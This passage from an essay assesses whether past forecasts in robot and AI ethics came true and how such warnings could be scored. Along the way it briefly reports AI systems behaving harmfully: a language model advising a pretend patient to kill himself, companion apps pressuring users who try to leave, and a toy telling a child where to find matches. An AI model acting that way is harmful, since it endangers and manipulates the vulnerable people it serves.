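| Talk of old people choosing robot care could fulfil itself (Sparrow) | Undecided for lack of data |

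## Do today's AI ethics forecasts avoid the same weaknesses?

Today's forecasts avoid some of these weaknesses. Most current warnings about chatbots concern products that already have millions of users, so researchers can test the warnings within months, without waiting for a market to appear. But the warnings still rarely come with a date or a probability, and hardly anyone goes back to check them. In the few AI forecasts that do include numbers, forecasters underestimated the pace of progress, which is the opposite of the error in the robot forecasts.

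### The "if and then" objection

Some philosophers doubt that ethicists should make predictions at all. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticized a pattern in writing about nanotechnology and human enhancement, in which a sentence begins with a remote possibility and ends with a present duty. For example, if science could extend life indefinitely, then we must support the research or be complicit in murder. The reader forgets the "if", and "an imagined future overwhelms the present". Another of his examples was a proposal to change criminal law to hold intelligent machines responsible. He attributed it to several people, including Ian Pearson, the futurologist who later forecast robot sex.

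Nordmann accepted the use of conditional statements but objected that people did not check whether the condition could come true. With global warming, he pointed out, governments and the public first made sure the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it. He also argued that ethical attention is scarce, so time spent on machines that read thoughts is taken away from deep-brain stimulation, which doctors were already using and which can alter a patient's mood.

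The Sharkeys' paper on robot nannies fits this pattern fairly well. They were "pretty sure" that a robot could keep a small child safe, and they focused mostly on what would follow. Sparrow and Sparrow fit it less well, because they asked which tasks robots could actually do. By 2015 critics were complaining that robot ethics in general had become too speculative. Their main example was the debate about whether robots could bear moral responsibility, when no laboratory had a realistic plan to build such a robot.

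During the coronavirus pandemic, Birhane and van Dijk made a similar complaint about robot rights in *A Misdirected Application Of AI Ethics*. They wanted ethicists to look at ordinary products such as the Roomba, which can map the inside of a home. That was good advice, given that pictures taken by test versions of the Roomba later leaked online.

### Sceptics make forecasts too

Deciding that something is too remote to discuss is also a forecast that can be wrong. Nordmann criticised the minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, which let paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. The speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute a few years later. According to the minutes, it might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann thought no existing trend supported that projection.

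In 2023 a team at Stanford University reported that a woman who could no longer speak clearly had communicated through brain implants at 62 words a minute, a bit less than half the speed of ordinary conversation. The workshop had predicted the direction of the technology correctly but set the date too early. Nordmann was still partly right, since the implants detected the woman's attempts to move her mouth and did not read her thoughts.

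The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2006 that nobody could safely assume the world of 2050 would lack human-level AI, so people should consider the possibility. Nordmann called the prospect "incredible" and replied that being unable to rule something out is a poor reason to plan for it. Birhane and van Dijk wrote that past predictions of this kind had all "proven empty". The year 2050 has not arrived, but by 2026 hundreds of millions of people were talking to AI systems, so it would have been useful to study in 2007 how people would treat a machine that talks well.

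Nordmann's objection to the argument "we can't rule it out" still holds. The argument applies to human hibernation as much as to chatbots, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

### The case for looking ahead

The main defence of anticipatory ethics, made by Brey (2012) in *Anticipating Ethical Issues in Emerging IT*, is that if ethicists wait until a technology's effects are clear, changing it will have become much harder and more expensive. One cautious option is to discuss only problems that almost any version of the technology will have, such as the radioactive waste from nuclear power. Brey thought this safe but too narrow, because many problems come from particular products and the ways people use them.

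Brey proposed that ethicists look first at a technology in general, then at the devices it is likely to produce, and then at how particular people will use them in particular places. The last two steps require forecasts, which ethicists can take from existing studies or get by questioning experts, including historians and marketing specialists as well as engineers. They then compare the results with a checklist of values such as privacy and autonomy. Ideally, Brey wrote, the forecasting would produce "a systematic timed prediction" of devices and uses, which very little of the early robot literature came close to providing.

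Brey (2017), in *Ethics of Emerging Technology*, used household robots to show what can be known in advance. If several companies are developing them, they will probably be on sale soon, and if they store personal information, they will bring new privacy risks. Both predictions were safe, and the second describes the robot vacuum cases well. Brey thought nobody could reliably say whether robots would have superhuman intelligence and consciousness within thirty years. He thought forecasts tend to be more reliable when they cover the next one to five years and when they concern products already in development.

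Brey, who used foresight methods himself, acknowledged that foresight studies had often been completely wrong and that nobody had thoroughly tested the current techniques. He also described the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's alternative, which treats the launch of a technology as an experiment on society. Companies would introduce a product gradually, contain the hazards, protect vulnerable people and learn as they went. This approach would have suited companion chatbots, which reached teenagers long before anyone had run a trial lasting even a month.

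Nanoethicists defended early discussion by arguing that raising an irrelevant worry does less harm than being caught unprepared. Nordmann and Rip (2009) replied in *Mind the gap revisited* that this ignores what else the ethicists could have done. Their objection is fair, but it does not settle much without numbers. For example, a 1% chance of harming ten million people means 100,000 victims on average, which is more than a certain harm to 50,000. Neither side usually supplies the figures for such a comparison.

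### What would count as success?

The two camps also judge warnings by different standards. Brey considers a foresight study useful if it identifies "plausible" futures, meaning those with a non-negligible chance of happening. Nordmann wants ethicists to judge the promises researchers are making now, and would consider them successful if they exposed an empty promise or noticed a neglected problem in an existing product.

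Part of the disagreement resembles a familiar trade-off in testing search engines and medical screening, between precision and recall:

precision = warnings that came true ÷ warnings that events have tested

recall = harms that somebody had warned of ÷ harms that happened

Suppose ethicists publish 20 warnings, ten of them can be checked against events, and four of those come true. Five serious harms occur, including the four predicted. Precision, the share of checked warnings that came true, is 40%, and recall, the share of serious harms that were predicted, is 80%. Adding a hundred vague warnings would probably raise recall and lower precision. Brey worries more about missing a harm, while Nordmann worries more about wasting attention on harms that never come.

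A sensible standard would measure both precision and recall, and whether each warning was early and specific enough for a designer to act on. Early robot ethics had trouble with recall as well as precision. Robot ethicists didn't foresee companies shutting down their servers, and they hardly considered that a toy might tell a child where to find matches.

Some speculative work is not meant as a forecast. De Pagter quotes David Gunkel, a philosopher who writes on robot rights, for whom the task of ethics is to "stress-test" existing moral views. A thought experiment about a robot can do that even if nobody ever builds the robot, just as one about a runaway tram can. Armin Grunwald, a German scholar of technology assessment, accepts that speculation has a place in thinking about future technology but says it should not count as applied ethics. That distinction would have helped readers in 2010,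 who could not easily tell whether a paper on robot nannies was a thought experiment or a warning to parents.

### How past technology forecasts scored

Several researchers have graded old forecasts. The best known of these forecasts come from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each one on a five-point scale from "Bingo" through "Not Yet" to "What were they thinking?". A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay", the second-best grade.

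About 45% of the forecasts were correct. The successes included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to the home. Human hibernation and mining by nuclear explosion ranked near the bottom. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half in every other field.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, asked how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They wrote that they would "probably agree" with 90–95% of the estimates, which could mean several things. But they also gave a shorter list of "less likely" possibilities, at odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities of roughly 17% to 83%. The main hundred must therefore have seemed more than 83% likely. If they gave each one 90%, their average Brier score was

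0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45

Somebody who knew nothing and answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is much better.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Specialists were no more accurate about their own subjects than other people were. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which is a bad sign for ethicists, who mostly write about effects.

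The most encouraging result comes from a 2018 study by Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army's research laboratory, who assessed forecasts that various writers made in the 1990s about military technology in 2020. They judged the forecasts quite accurate overall, and more accurate about gathering and processing information than about physical effects. Albright's panel had found a similar advantage for computing. David Levy's forecasts also fit this pattern, since he was much more accurate about robots' conversation than about their bodies.

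### Why these scores don't transfer to warnings

The 45% success rate of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts can't be fairly compared with the share of ethical warnings that came true, for several reasons. The first is that it's unclear which warnings to count. Kahn and Wiener's forecasts all had the same deadline, so each could be judged in 2000, but a conditional warning can be judged only if its condition was met. Suppose there were 100 warnings about a machine, 80 were never tested because few people bought it, and 12 of the other 20 came true. The success rate is 12% if the untested warnings count and 60% if they don't, and neither figure is obviously right.

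The difficulty of the forecasts matters too. Nobody in 1967 asked ordinary educated people to judge the same 100 innovations, so we can't tell whether 45% was impressive. Ethics predictions also vary in difficulty. After ELIZA, it was easy to predict that some lonely people would become attached to a talking machine, and getting that right shows less skill than correctly naming the year in which a product would appear.

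Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for better evidence on forecasts at least ten years ahead, but judged the existing audits, including Kott and Perconti's, too flawed to be very informative. He then commissioned another, which Mullins completed in 2018, and found its results hard to learn from as well. Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "many menial robot services" to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". To score it, someone would have to decide how many services count as "many" and whether a chess computer has a high IQ. A 1972 forecast was easier to score. It put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, slightly above the true figure of about 370.

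Muehlhauser also noticed that even famous forecasting projects seldom included a plan to check the results. Without such a plan, forecasters have little reason to care about accuracy. Nordmann and Rip had made much the same point about nanotechnology, where they saw "little incentive or institutional structure to deliver reality checks".

### How people anticipate AI harms now

AI ethics forecasts today usually start with a taxonomy, a classified list of possible harms. In December 2021 Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, published one for language models, with 21 risks in six groups. Such lists are good for recall, the share of actual harms that a forecast includes. Theirs covered dangerous advice, and cited a test in which a language model told a pretend patient that he should kill himself. Writers on companion robots had barely touched on that danger.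 But a company can't tell from such a list which risks to deal with first, because the list gives no probabilities.

Experts usually write the taxonomies, and they may overlook what matters to other people. Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos therefore asked 106 Americans to write short stories about how personal chatbots might affect people and society, for better or worse, and to explain why those effects mattered (*My Future with My Chatbot*, 2024).

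This method can uncover worries that a committee would not think of, but it can't show how likely they are, and the researchers did not intend it to. They asked for creative and plausible stories and gave the bonus to those they rated highly, which rewards a good story more than a correct one. Participants also first read about chatbots' limitations, including inaccuracy, bias and poor privacy, so stories on those subjects may partly reflect the briefing.

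In Axelsson and colleagues' workshops on wellbeing robots, the form that participants filled in similarly asked about data security and emotional effects. One participant worried that a robot might stand in for absent parents during a "critical attachment period in young children". The Sharkeys raised almost the same fear in 2008 and 2010. Its reappearance in 2025 shows that people still care about it, but is not new evidence that it will come true.

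Impact assessments are more formal. A developer or regulator reviews a product's likely uses and records who might be harmed and what could be done about it. Kieslich and colleagues point out that this is hard for a general chatbot, which has no fixed purpose. Unlike a robot built to lift people, the same chatbot may be used to draft a letter or comfort a widow. The EU's AI Act refers to "reasonably foreseeable" risks, and which risks count as foreseeable depends partly on how thoroughly people have looked for them.

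Unlike forecasts, incident databases record harms after they occur. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, relies heavily on news reports. It can show that a harm is possible, and sometimes that it recurs, but not its rate, because nobody knows how many similar conversations ended well and journalists are much more likely to cover a death than a slow loss of friends. A similar record of discontinued robots might still have alerted early robot ethicists to the closures they missed.

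### Four claims about emotional reliance

Two documents make a fair test of recent warnings. One is Weidinger and colleagues' list, which appeared less than a year before ChatGPT. The other is *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a book-length report that Iason Gabriel and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities published in April 2024. The two documents are not independent, since Gabriel and Weidinger worked on both. The four claims below paraphrase their warnings about human-like AI, chosen because later studies provide relevant evidence.

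| Claim | Verdict at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| People who see a chatbot as human-like may trust it too much and use it unsafely (Weidinger and colleagues, 2021) | Undecided for lack of data |
| People may reveal private feelings to a chatbot, which others could exploit (Weidinger and colleagues, 2021) | Borne out for the revealing; undecided for the exploiting |
| People may become emotionally dependent on AI assistants (Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) | Borne out for some users; nobody knows how many |
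| People used to obliging AI may lose interest in human relationships (Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) | Undecided for lack of data |

The first claim is that human-like design causes people to rely on chatbots unsafely. Some people clearly have relied on chatbots in dangerous situations, and the families who sued Character.AI blamed its human-like design among other things, but the settlements did not establish whether the design was to blame. Kirk and colleagues showed that a warmer chatbot produces more attachment, but they did not measure whether attached users followed bad advice. A direct test would have a warm chatbot and a cold one give people the same wrong answer on a harmless subject, and count how many people accepted it from each.

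The second claim was already half true long before 2021, since Weizenbaum's students had confided in ELIZA, so it deserves little credit as a prediction. It is harder to establish that what users confide is exploited. Companion apps put emotional pressure on users who try to leave, but that pressure does not depend on what the users have confided. The proposed sale of Character.AI's chats shows that private conversations can have commercial value, but it does not show that anyone has used them against the people who wrote them.

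Gabriel and colleagues deserve more credit for the third claim, because they expected dependence on general assistants when most attention was on apps designed for romance or friendship. The survey by Kirk and colleagues later supported that emphasis. The idea of dependence itself was not new, since Replika's users had already mourned their altered companions in 2023. The fourth claim is Sherry Turkle's old warning about undemanding company, and the evidence on it is still mixed.

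All four claims have been tested, which is an improvement on the robot warnings. The products spread so quickly that the conditions for testing them came about almost at once. None of the claims is wrong, but it would be hard for any of them to fail, because each is only a claim that something "may" happen to an unstated number of people by an unstated date.

### Forecasts with numbers

Surveys in which experts give dates and probabilities avoid this fault, but the answers can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. As a group, they gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every occupation becoming fully automatable, the 50% date was 2116. The two questions are very close in meaning, but the answers are 69 years apart, so a reader who sees only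 one will get a misleading idea of what experts believe.

Some numerical forecasts can now be checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on earlier questions. Participants forecast when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems from two companies reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and the AI specialists at 8.6%. Their Brier scores on the question are about 0.95 and 0.84, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

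One miss is weak evidence, but both groups also underestimated AI's progress on three other tests in the tournament. Delays in robot hardware are a poor guide to progress in software. Someone who had studied Roxxxy and the Korean robot targets might have concluded that machines always arrive later than predicted, and would then have forecast AI badly.

These forecasts were also about what AI can do. Nobody seems to have run a tournament of similar size on loneliness, dependence or children's attachment. Such questions are harder to write because dependence, unlike winning a mathematics medal, has to be defined and then measured with a survey.

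### What carries over from the robots?

The greatest difference is speed. Robot ethicists could debate nursery robots for ten years while no family owned one. A chatbot company can change its product for tens of millions of people in one afternoon, so only weeks may pass between the first plausible warning and the first victims. Forecasts therefore cover a period closer to the one to five years in which Brey thought forecasting worked best, but there is less time to act on a correct one.

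Evidence is also easier to collect. Every conversation with an online chatbot passes through a server, whereas researchers who studied Paro had to film care home residents. But the companies hold most of that evidence and choose what to release. Outsiders can run their own trials, as Kirk and colleagues did, but a language model may be out of date before a study of it is published. Robot researchers seldom had this problem. Paro, for example, stayed much the same for years. Chatbot researchers can reduce the problem by testing a feature that many models share, such as warmth, instead of a single brand.

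Other weaknesses have carried over almost unchanged. Writers on AI still repeat companies' user totals, including old ones, much as earlier writers repeated Roxxxy's 4,000 orders. And nobody has yet committed to a date for reviewing most of the warnings.

That last fault is the easiest to fix. Kirk and colleagues found that 4% of British adults used AI daily for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. An ethicist who expects reliance to grow could give a 60% probability that a similar survey in 2029 will find at least 10%. She could add a second forecast about harm, such as a 30% chance that a year-long randomised trial, if someone runs one, will find that companion users spend at least a tenth less time with friends. Readers could check the first forecast in 2029, but the second would remain untested if nobody ran the trial.

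Keeping a promise to check forecasts takes persistence, even for an organisation that believes in doing so. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, attaches probabilities and deadlines to predictions about its own grants. By March 2022 it had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 were ready to score. It had scored 743 of those, or 55%, and was leaving many of the others until the grants came up for renewal. Ethicists who publish a warning and move on to the next technology never set a date for checking it.
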